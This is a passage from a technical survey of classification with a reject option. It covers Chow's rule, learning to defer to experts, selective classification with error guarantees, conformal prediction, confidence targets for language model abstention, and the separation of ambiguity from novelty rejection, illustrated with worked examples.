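At each x, the lowest expected value of this function is 3 − 2d times the smallest of q, d and 1 − q, and the minimizing h and r make the same decision as Chow's rule. They compared this method with the bent hinge loss on seven public data sets at d = 0.25, and the new method had a significantly lower cost on five of them. On images of skin, the cost fell from 0.158 to 0.043. When they changed the bent hinge method's threshold so that it rejected as many inputs as the new method, it made 13.5% errors, compared with 3.0% for the new method.

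Some of the other results are less impressive, since rejecting every input gives a loss of 0.25. On one data set, the bent hinge method had a loss of 0.261, which is worse than having no classifier. On the liver data, the new method rejected 98% of inputs and had a loss of 0.248.

This approach depends on learning the two functions together. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejector sharing no information with the classifier typically serves only for novelty rejection, because it can compare an input with the training data but has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

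### More than two classes

Extending the separate rejector to many classes proved difficult. Ni and colleagues tried in 2019 and left open whether any suitable surrogate loss existed, that is, a tractable substitute whose minimization leads to the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) avoided the problem by treating rejection as one more class. For an input of class y, their loss is

−log(output for y) − (1 − d) log(output for "reject")

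where the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The expected loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the posteriors and to 1 − d. If three classes have posteriors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and d is 0.1, the best outputs are 0.37, 0.11 and 0.05, with 0.47 for rejection. The model rejects whenever 1 − d exceeds the largest posterior, which is Chow's rule again. In fact, these are the channels of Chow's 1957 machine, rescaled to add up to 1.

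This is convenient for neural networks, which need only one more output, but it can rule out solutions that a separate rejector allows. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, gives a geometric example. Points are spread evenly over a disc, and a straight line cuts off a part where both classes are equally likely. A second line separates the two classes in the rest. A linear classifier and a separate linear rejector solve this exactly. With linear scores for the two classes and for rejection, however, the border of the rejected region bends where it crosses the class boundary, so it cannot follow the first line.

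Mao also constructed surrogate losses for a separate rejector with any number of classes, which answered the question Ni and colleagues had left open. The guarantees hold for a particular family of models, even when training has only partly minimized the loss, whereas earlier proofs assumed an unrestricted family and perfect minimization in the limit. One version trains the classifier first and the rejector afterwards, which helps when retraining a large classifier would take days. On three standard sets of small images, this two-stage version consistently had a lower cost than the extra-class method. Training both parts at once gave results comparable to the extra-class method.

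### Deferring to an expert

A fixed cost of rejection assumes that whoever receives the rejected input does equally well on all of them. A clerk may read a clean character almost perfectly and a smudged one hardly better than the machine. Learning to defer, a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, takes this into account by charging for the expert's errors as well as the classifier's. If both kinds of error cost 1, the best rule, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) states it, is to defer when

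P(expert is right | x) ≥ largest posterior

The left side generally varies with x, and Chow's rule is the special case in which it is always 1 − t. If the machine's largest posterior for a smudged character is 70% and the clerk reads such characters correctly 60% of the time, the machine should classify it, although Chow's rule at t = 0.1 would reject it. The expert may also have information that the machine lacks, such as a patient's history, and so do better than any classifier limited to x.

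With several experts, the system chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines an expert's cost as the loss from that expert's prediction plus a fee, and considers experts who receive additional advice. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds an intermediate option, in which the human expert decides with guidance from the AI system.

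The fees and accuracies must be known or learned, which brings back the problem of estimation. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) returns to the plug-in approach. It estimates the class posteriors and each expert's probability of being right separately, and bounds the excess loss of the resulting decisions in terms of the errors in these estimates. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the case where a few experts are the best choice for most inputs, which leaves the learner few examples of when a specialist would do better. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the available experts to change during learning, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* treats experts whose reliability changes over time.

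### Inputs outside the training average

Methods based on class thresholds, plug-in rules, the bent hinge loss or separate rejectors all fit their rules to an average over labelled examples of the known classes. Deferral methods do the same but also use an expert's record. With unlimited data, the average weights each input x by its density p(x), so decisions where p(x) is zero don't affect it.

In the example on the line, the rejector r(x) = x − 1 is optimal for inputs between 0 and 3, but it accepts x = 1,000, which the classifier labels B. A rejector that also rejected everything above 3 would have the same average loss, so the training objective doesn't favor it. At such points, a learned rule's behavior depends on the shape of the functions in the model family, or sometimes on a convention. In Kalan and colleagues' method, each class has a range of inputs that can receive its label,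 and the classifier rejects an input in both ranges. It labels an input in neither range, by default as the first class.

Learned rules can fail on inputs far less remote than that. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested deferral on images with added blur and noise. When the classifier and the deferral rule were trained together, lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made the system defer less often rather than more. Training them separately avoided this problem, but performance on noisy images was poor. These images were degraded versions of familiar ones, and an unknown input can differ far more from the training data.

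## Selective classification in deep networks and language models

Chow's rule requires the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error, which users often can't supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Few people could say how many needless handovers are worth one avoided mistake. Users can more easily say that at most 2% of accepted labels may be wrong, or that staff have time to check one input in five. Research on deep networks usually states the problem in one of these two forms and calls it selective classification.

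### A target in place of a cost

A user may want the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within a target, or the lowest selective risk that still leaves a given share of inputs labelled. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Průša and Voráček proved that these two problems and Chow's cost-based problem have solutions of the same form. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, then accepts the input if that loss is below a threshold and rejects the input if it is above. Only the value of the threshold differs between the three problems. When all errors cost the same, the expected loss is the probability of error, 1 − m(x), and the solution is Chow's rule.

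The reason is the exchange argument behind Chow's 1957 proof. If a rule accepts a risky input and rejects an equally common, safer one, swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and reduces errors in all three problems.

In the two-class example with means −1 and +1, three different requests lead to three thresholds.

| What the user fixes | Threshold t | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
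| A rejection costs a tenth as much as an error | 0.10 | 48% | 3.7% |
| Selective risk of at most 5% | 0.14 | 57% | 5.0% |
| Coverage of at least 80% | 0.30 | 80% | 9.8% |

A 5% target allows a threshold as high as 14% because selective risk, as before, stays well below t.

Sometimes the best rule has to choose at random which ambiguous inputs to accept. In Chow's example with two uniformly distributed classes, a threshold alone accepts either all the ambiguous inputs or none. To keep selective risk at or below 10%, the best rule accepts a random five-sevenths of them, which gives 89% coverage.

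The solution uses the probabilities of error only to rank the inputs, so any score that puts them in the same order works equally well with the right cut-off. Researchers therefore compare scores by their risk-coverage curves. To draw one, they sort the test inputs by score, accept them one at a time from the most confident down, and plot selective risk against coverage. The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. In the two-class example it is about 5.4%, compared with 15.9% for a rejector that rejects at random. Franc and colleagues also devised a loss that approximates this area and can be used to train a score for any existing classifier. In their experiments, the learned scores consistently beat common baselines and matched methods that work for only one kind of model.

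The share of inputs a classifier must reject to reach a low error rate depends on how far apart the classes are. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, analysed this for two normally distributed classes. If each class mean lies 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, a classifier that labels every input has an error rate of 0.62%, and rejecting only 2.7% of inputs cuts it to 0.1%. Without rejection, the means would have to be 3.1 standard deviations from the midpoint to reach the same error rate. Ndaoud and colleagues proved that the share of inputs that must be rejected shrinks toward zero along with the target error rate, provided the classes are more than half as far apart as they would need to be to reach that target without rejection.

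### Setting the threshold on held-out data

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities of error, so a threshold that seems to give 2% errors may give 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method turns any confidence score into a rule with a guarantee. It needs a trained network, m labelled examples that played no part in the training, a target risk, and a small probability δ of missing the target. For each threshold it tries, it counts the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, j. It then solves this equation for b:

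sum over i from 0 to j of C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ′

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing j errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, a sample with so few errors would be a stroke of luck with a probability below δ′.

The algorithm looks for the best threshold by binary search. It sorts the examples by score and starts in the middle. If b is below the target, it lowers the cut-off to accept more examples, and otherwise it raises the cut-off. The search takes about log₂ m steps for m examples. A lucky sample could make the bound false at any step, so the algorithm sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the total probability of a false bound below δ. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, there are 13 steps, and a 1% guarantee requires at least 943 accepted examples even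 if the classifier labels all of them correctly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv mainly used the softmax response as the score. The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The softmax response is the largest result. It is the network's estimate of m(x), so applying a threshold to it is Chow's rule with estimated posteriors. The bound holds even when these estimates are poor, but a score that ranks the inputs badly will give low coverage.

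They tested the method on three labelled photo datasets: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They used half of each validation set to choose the threshold and the other half to test it.

| Task | Target risk | Coverage on test half | Selective risk on test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
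| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

The last row was the main result of 2017, a guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the error was at most 2% at almost 60% coverage. A prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, which makes the task much easier, as the row above shows. The stated confidence also looks too high. On the half used to set the threshold, about 25,000 images, the rule accepted 59.4% and got 1.81% of those wrong, or about 269 errors in 14,850. For these counts, the equation gives an error limit of about 2.3% at 99.9% confidence, and a limit of 2% at only about 95% confidence.

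The proof assumes that future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Suppose a rule meets a 2% target at 59% coverage, and then 5% of the inputs it receives belong to none of its classes. If it accepts half of these, its selective risk rises to about 6%, because every label it gives them is wrong. The bound does not cover this case because the held-out examples contained no such inputs.

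Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax response with a more elaborate score, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two did equally well on the CIFAR images. On ImageNet, with one guess per image and 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% for the softmax response and more than 20% for Monte Carlo dropout.

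Geifman and El-Yaniv expected a larger gain from training the classifier and the rejector together, and in 2019 they published SelectiveNet, which does so for a chosen coverage. One output gives the label and another decides whether to accept the input. Training minimizes the average loss on accepted examples, plus a penalty if coverage falls below the target. A third output must label every example, so the network also learns from those it rejects. SelectiveNet had lower selective risk than the softmax response of an ordinary network. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng and colleagues kept the classifiers trained by SelectiveNet and similar methods but replaced the rejectors with the classifiers' own softmax scores. Selective risk fell further, so the earlier gains had come from better classifiers rather than from the special rejectors.

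### Error guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, also relies on held-out examples, but it produces a set of labels for each input instead of a single label. It starts from a measure of how strange an example looks, such as 1 minus the network's probability for its label. To decide whether a new input could be a B, the method pairs the input with the label B. It then finds the share of examples, among the held-out ones and the new pair itself, that are at least as strange as the new pair. If this share is above a chosen level ε, the method adds B to the set. It repeats the test for every other label.

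If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the prediction set misses its true label with probability at most ε. This is because the new example's strangeness is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it falls among the strangest 5%, for example, at most 5% of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the class densities or the quality of the network, which is why statisticians call it distribution-free.

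With two classes, a set can contain one label, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn the method into a classifier that accepts an input only if its set contains exactly one label. The error rate among accepted inputs is then not ε. Ndaoud and colleagues warn against this confusion: sets that contain the true label 95% of the time on average may do much worse when they contain only one label. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so

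ε = P(empty) + P(single) × selective risk

selective risk = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

Suppose ε is 5% and, out of 1,000 inputs, 10 get an empty set, 600 get one label and 390 get both. Of the 50 expected errors, 10 are the empty sets. The other 40 fall on the 600 accepted inputs, so the estimated selective risk is 6.7%. The user can make this estimate without knowing the inputs' true labels.

The formula is exact when the true label arrives after each prediction and the method breaks ties at random. In ordinary use the calibration set stays fixed, and it may happen to be unrepresentative. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the overall error rate is at most ε, the user has to run the method at the lower level

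ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

where h is the number of calibration examples. With 500 examples and δ = 5%, a 10% error rate requires a level of 4.5%. The limit on selective risk is then (ε − P(empty)) / P(single), with the original ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print the lowered level in the numerator, but their own derivation leads to the original one, and the printed version makes the limit look lower than it is.

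A classifier can have low error and still accept too few inputs to be useful. On a data set with 41 features per example, a version based on nearest neighbours accepted at most about 40% of inputs at any level. Raising ε removes labels from the sets, which leaves some two-label sets with one label but also empties some one-label sets.

The guarantee is "distribution-free" in that the data can come from any source, but that source can't change. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new inputs is equally probable. This assumption is slightly weaker than the independent draws that Geifman and El-Yaniv assume, but it still fails if new kinds of input appear after calibration.

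### Accepting only where all consistent classifiers agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked when a classifier can label some inputs without making any errors. They assumed that one classifier in a known family labels every input correctly. Many classifiers in the family usually fit all the training examples, and the correct one must be among them. Their rule accepts an input x if all of these classifiers give it the same label, which must then be correct, and rejects x otherwise.

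Suppose the family consists of cut-offs on a line. In the training data, the largest A is at −0.2 and the smallest B is at 0.3. Every cut-off between these two points fits the data, so the rule rejects inputs in the gap and accepts all others. With n training examples, the gap contains on average about 2/(n + 1) of future inputs, so 99 examples give an average coverage of about 98%.

With several measurements, a linear classifier separates the classes by a flat boundary. The rule labels x as B exactly when no flat boundary could separate the classes if x were an A. This happens if x lies behind the Bs as seen from the As, meaning that a straight line from the region the As span to x passes through the region the Bs span. Such a line can continue forever past the Bs, so the accepted region is unbounded. Even in the one-dimensional example, the rule accepts x = 1,000,000 as a B.

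Unlike the other guarantees, the guarantee of zero error doesn't require future inputs to come from the same source as the training data, though the estimate of coverage does. The guarantee assumes that the family contains a classifier that is right everywhere. No label is right for an unknown input, so this assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

### Confidence targets for language models

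A language model that answers in free text can abstain by writing "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess too often because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

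"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes adding a confidence target, s, to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than s confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses s/(1 − s) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

This is Chow's rule. Let q be the probability that the model's best answer is right. The expected score for giving that answer is

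q − (1 − q) × s/(1 − s) = (q − s)/(1 − s)

which is positive only if q is greater than s. Chow's formula for the reject threshold gives the same result. Counting points as negative costs, a right answer costs −1, an abstention costs 0 and a mistake costs s/(1 − s), so

t = (0 + 1) / (s/(1 − s) + 1) = 1 − s

Chow's rule rejects when the largest posterior is below 1 − t, which equals s. The question now includes the costs, so a single model can adapt to different ones. The possible answers no longer form a fixed list, and the posterior becomes the probability that a sentence the model generated is true.

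A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and cites Chow for the idea of penalizing errors. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. With one point off for each mistake, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

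The same paper tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time, which had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when the same penalty applied but was not mentioned.

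The models abstained more as the stated target rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Some developers and testers now subtract points for mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, scores models from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that gives as many right as wrong answers. Only three models scored above zero at its launch, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most scores, so results before and after it are not comparable. Anthropic has also reported a "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A penalty of 1 sets a fixed confidence threshold of 50%, which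 is too low for a question about the load limit of a lift and perhaps too high for a brainstorming session. Stating the threshold in each question would solve this in tests, but as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely do so in everyday questions.

### Training models to follow a target

How well an existing model follows a stated confidence threshold can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 four-way multiple-choice questions that instructed models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made the model abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of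 100%.

Training might make this more dependable. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu and colleagues specified that a single model should work for every target without retraining or losing accuracy, and that at least a share s of the answers it gives should be right. One of their methods chose targets at random during training and rewarded the model by the scoring rule above. The resulting model made about the same number of mistakes at each target.

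*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the way the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer receives a reward of −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, while an abstention receives 0 at both. After normalization, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 at either target. This removes the size of the penalty, which was the only part of the reward that depended on the target. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the algorithm lost this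 information most of the time.

He and colleagues left out the division. High targets then produced penalties large enough to dominate training, so the researchers multiplied all rewards at target s by (1 − s)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This common factor doesn't change whether answering has a positive expected reward, so the best policy is still Chow's rule.

A small model (4 billion parameters) trained in this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and on about 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, but at the 90% target its accuracy was still about 9 points too low.

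Factual recall accounted for most of the shortfall. A larger version with 30 billion parameters met its accuracy targets almost perfectly on three mathematics benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of short factual questions, it fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, about as far as a model trained with no reward for abstaining. A model whose answers were right 8% of the time at every target would fall short by 38 points. The model rewarded for abstaining did abstain more often on these questions, and so lost fewer points in scoring, but it barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

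He and colleagues also compared their larger model with one that outputs a numerical confidence with each answer, so that an outside rule can reject answers whose confidence is below the target. The two models had similar risk-coverage curves, though the one trained on targets could reach lower coverage.

A stated target therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least s among the model's answers only if q, its estimate of being right, is correct for the questions people ask. Someone who needs a guarantee can tune the target like any other threshold, by running the model at several targets on held-out questions, calculating Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound for each, and using a target whose bound is low enough. The bound then holds for future questions from the same source as the held-out ones.

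## Ambiguity and novelty as different reasons to reject

To catch inputs that come from a different source than the training data, a classifier needs a measure other than the posterior, and the usual choice is the input density. The two kinds of rejection then have simple definitions:

ambiguity rejection: reject x when m(x) < 1 − t

novelty rejection: reject x when p(x) < C

Here m(x) is again the largest posterior, p(x) is the input density, and C is a second threshold. Ambiguity rejection compares the known classes with one another at x, while novelty rejection uses their combined density to measure how often they produce inputs like x. Neither m(x) nor p(x) determines the other. In the two-class example with means −1 and +1, x = 0 and x = 1 have almost the same density but very different posteriors.

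*Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks* (1996), a textbook by the statistician Brian Ripley, treats ambiguity and novelty as separate outputs. In its opening chapter, a classifier may name a class, report that the example belongs to none of the classes (an "outlier"), or report that the example is too hard ("doubt"). A diagnostic aid should flag a patient who apparently has an unknown disease, and it should request a senior doctor's opinion when there is real doubt between known diseases.

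Reporting doubtful cases and outliers separately is useful because they call for different follow-up. A slower method or a more expensive measurement may settle a doubtful case, but neither can find the right label for an outlier, because that label is not among the existing classes. Someone has to add a class, perhaps after checking whether the outliers collected so far form a cluster.

### The rule of Dubuisson and Masson

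Engineers who monitor machinery meet this problem constantly. They have measurements from normal operation and from some faults, but other faults have never occurred, or would cost too much to provoke. Dubuisson and Masson addressed this situation in 1993 in *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes*. They renamed Chow's rejection "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs far from the training data, according to Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. Their rule has three steps:

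1. If p(x) is below C, reject x as novel.
2. Otherwise, if m(x) is below 1 − t, reject x as ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, give x the label with the largest posterior.

The order of the tests affects only the reason the classifier reports. If the two means were −5 and +5 instead of −1 and +1, an input at x = 0 would fail both tests, with a density of 0.0000015 and posteriors of 50% each. The rule reports it as novel, which is sensible because hardly any inputs from A or B fall there.

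The losses assigned to errors and rejections determine t, but deriving C from them also requires knowing how common unknown inputs are and where they fall. C also depends on the units of measurement, because switching from centimetres to millimetres divides every density by ten. In practice, a designer can choose what share of known inputs to wrongly reject as novel, such as 1%, and set C accordingly.

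A study of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, shows what the density test adds and what it leaves out. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, 1999) had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one so aged that the car just reached its emission limit, because ageing more on a test bench was too expensive. They set t at 0.3, so a label required a posterior above 70%, and C at 0.02.

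The density test rejects both a half-aged converter, which is still good, and one in worse condition than the aged reference, which should trigger a warning. To tell these apart, Boatas and colleagues marked out two regions of the measurement space, one between the two references and one beyond the aged reference. They labeled a low-density input in the first region an "unknown good catalyst" and one in the second a "worst catalyst". They rejected low-density inputs elsewhere without a further label.

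Inside such a region, the density test is equivalent to adding a class that is spread evenly over the region's volume V and has the prior

C / (1/V + C)

With C = 0.02 and V = 10, for example, the prior is one sixth. Boatas and colleagues conceded that real converters do not follow the assumed even spread, and they had not yet measured false alarms on the road.

### A density threshold for each class

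A single threshold on p(x) rejects more members of classes that are rare or widely spread. Suppose A and B are equally common and far apart, and that A has a standard deviation of 1 and B of 10. With C at 0.01, the rule rejects 1.4% of As and 24% of Bs, because the Bs are spread over ten times the range. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 but makes up only 1% of inputs, its contribution to p(x) never exceeds 0.004, so the rule rejects all its members as novel if it lies far from the other classes. In fault diagnosis, the known faults may well be this rare.

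Setting a separate threshold for each class avoids this. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) traces the approach to work by Muzzolini, Yang and Pierson in 1998. In one simple version, the classifier finds the class with the largest posterior and accepts x only if that class's own density, p(x | k), reaches a threshold Cₖ. The novelty test then doesn't use the prior, and the designer can set each Cₖ to reject the same share of its class. Rejecting 1% of a normally distributed class puts the limit 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, whatever the class's variance or prior.

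### Five test inputs

Five inputs to the two-class example show what each test can detect. Here t is 0.2, so a label needs a posterior of at least 80%, and C is 0.0133, which rejects the 1% of known inputs below −3.33 or above 3.33.

| Input | True class | Input density | Largest posterior | Posterior test | Density test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | A or B | 0.242 | 50% | rejects | accepts |
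| x = 20 | unknown | about 10⁻⁷⁹ | almost 100% | accepts as B | rejects |
| x = 4.5 | B | 0.0004 | 99.99% | accepts as B | rejects |
| x = 0 | unknown | 0.242 | 50% | rejects | accepts |
| x = 1 | unknown | 0.226 | 88% | accepts as B | accepts |

The ambiguity test rejects the known input at 0 but misses the distant one at 20, and the novelty test does the reverse. A classifier that uses both tests rejects both inputs.

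The B at 4.5 is a false alarm. Only about one B in 4,300 lies that far above the mean, but a machine that reads millions of characters will read many of them. If C were lowered to 0.0004, the machine would accept this B, but it would also accept every unknown input between 3.33 and 4.5.

The posterior test rejects the unknown input at 0 only because A and B happen to be equally likely there. It would have accepted an unknown input at 1. Dalitz calls such rejections a "mere random side effect" of ambiguity rejection. If most of the unknown inputs in an experiment fall between the known classes, a posterior threshold can look like a working novelty detector.

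Neither test rejects the unknown input at x = 1, which has the same measurement as the most typical B. With a stricter posterior threshold of t = 0.1, the classifier does reject x = 1, but it also rejects every B there and 52% of all known inputs, and it still accepts an unknown input at x = 1.2. Any rule that uses only x must treat an unknown input the same way as a B with the same x, so separating them requires another measurement.

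Dalitz met this problem in two books of Byzantine chant, printed in 1825 and 1847. The scanned pages contained broken and touching symbols, symbols missing from the training data, and specks of noise. Dalitz used a version of the distance reject that Dubuisson and Masson had proposed for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which rejects a symbol if its average distance to the k nearest training examples is too large. To set the limit, Dalitz removed each training symbol in turn, measured its distance to the rest, and chose a limit that would reject a given share of good symbols. The classifier rejected a slightly higher share in the test, probably because people had picked the training symbols by hand and left out the poor ones.

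Of the 11,549 test symbols, 843 were broken, touching or unknown, and the distance test detected these well while rejecting few good symbols. It did much worse on the 2,771 specks of noise. Many of these looked like the notation's dots and commas, so they are cases like the unknown input at x = 1.

Deep networks have the same difficulty with unlisted classes that resemble listed ones. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) give the example of a shark or large fish of a kind absent from training. Its pattern of outputs may be too close to that of a known shark for a novelty test to reject it. Bendale and Boult therefore also use an uncertainty threshold, which helps only when the resemblance leaves the network unsure.

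### Scores that need not add up to 1

The posteriors alone cannot separate doubt from novelty, because they always add up to 1. Le Capitaine and Frélicot point out that scores without this constraint are often easier to work with. One such score for class k is

α / (α + squared distance from x to the centre of class k)

where the distance takes account of the spread of the class and α sets how quickly the score falls. With α = 1, the scores for A and B in the two-class example are both 0.5 at x = 0, and both below 0.003 at x = 20. Two middling scores indicate ambiguity and two tiny ones novelty. The posteriors at the same points are 50% and 50%, then 0% and 100%. At x = 1 the score for B is 1, its highest possible value, so the unknown input there still gets through.

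Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe the result as a set of classes, with one class for a clear case, several for an ambiguous one and none for an outlier. Conformal prediction also produces such sets, but an empty set means something different there. If the measure of strangeness is 1 minus the posterior, x = 20 gets the single label B at any level, and any empty sets occur around x = 0, where the classes overlap.

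### Garbage classes and score floors

Another way to handle unwanted inputs is to collect examples of them and train the classifier to recognise them as an extra class, often called a garbage or background class. Novelty rejection, by contrast, needs examples of the known classes only. Mozannar and Sontag's extra "reject" output is also different, because it is trained on examples of the known classes and has none of its own.

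Suppose the designer of the two-class example adds a garbage class, collecting examples with mean 6 and variance 1, and that this class is as common as each of the others. The border between B and garbage lies at 3.5. The classifier correctly labels x = 20 as garbage, although no garbage example lay near it. But it labels x = −20 as A with near certainty, because the garbage examples came from the other side. It also labels the B at 4.5 as garbage.

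A garbage class works only for unwanted inputs that resemble the ones collected to train it, or that happen to fall on its side of a decision boundary. Bendale and Boult call the collected kinds "known unknowns" and note that nobody can collect examples of every other kind. Dalitz makes the same objection in statistical terms, saying that Bayes' rule requires a distribution for the class "unknown", which the training data cannot provide.

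A garbage class may still be the better choice for recurring nuisances. An earlier system for the Byzantine chant books included samples of noise in its training data. This makes noise a known class, so deciding whether a mark is a speck or a dot becomes a problem of ambiguity, which Chow's rule can handle.

A third safeguard is to reject any input whose best score from the classifier itself falls below a floor. If the scores need not add up to 1, they can all be low at once, so a floor can reject inputs that Chow's rule would accept. But training on known characters does not require the scores to be low for an unknown input. In the two-class example, if the score for B keeps rising with x, then x = 20 passes any floor that a typical B passes.

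Boult, Cruz and colleagues argue in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that the two long-standing remedies, thresholds on uncertainty and garbage classes, are insufficient for unknown inputs. They say thresholds are insufficient because "uncertain is not unknown" and unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the classifier. The inputs at 20 and −20 support this.

### What a rejector needs to know

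"Ambiguity" has a wider meaning in some recent work than it had for Chow. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, so the only source of error was overlap between classes. Hendrickx and colleagues also use the term for errors that arise because the true relation between inputs and classes lies outside the family of models being considered.

Suppose every x between −1 and 1 is an A and every other x is a B. The classes do not overlap, so Chow's rule with the true posteriors never rejects. But a classifier limited to a single cut-off, such as A below 1 and B above it, mislabels everything below −1. Hendrickx and colleagues would call rejection there ambiguity rejection. A more flexible model removes this error but needs more computation and perhaps more data. Overlap between classes, by contrast, remains until someone adds a measurement.

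Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs for rejectors. A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier and does not use the classifier's output. A dependent rejector uses that output, usually by applying a threshold to a confidence score. An integrated rejector is part of the same model as the classifier.

Separated rejectors typically serve only for novelty rejection, because they have no information about the classifier's mistakes. To find the errors below −1 in the last example, such a rejector would need the classifier's cut-off or would have to be trained to imitate the classifier. It could detect overlap between classes more easily, by checking whether nearby training examples have different labels, as Hellman's neighbour vote does. Separated rejectors are therefore limited to novelty more by practice than by logic. Hendrickx and colleagues cite one exception,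 in which two networks are trained together but the rejector runs alone afterwards.

A filter can go in front of any existing classifier, avoids running the classifier on rejected inputs, and makes the reason for a rejection clear. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues study a two-stage design of this general kind in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*. One stage separates the known classes from each other, and the other encloses the known data to protect against new kinds of outlier.

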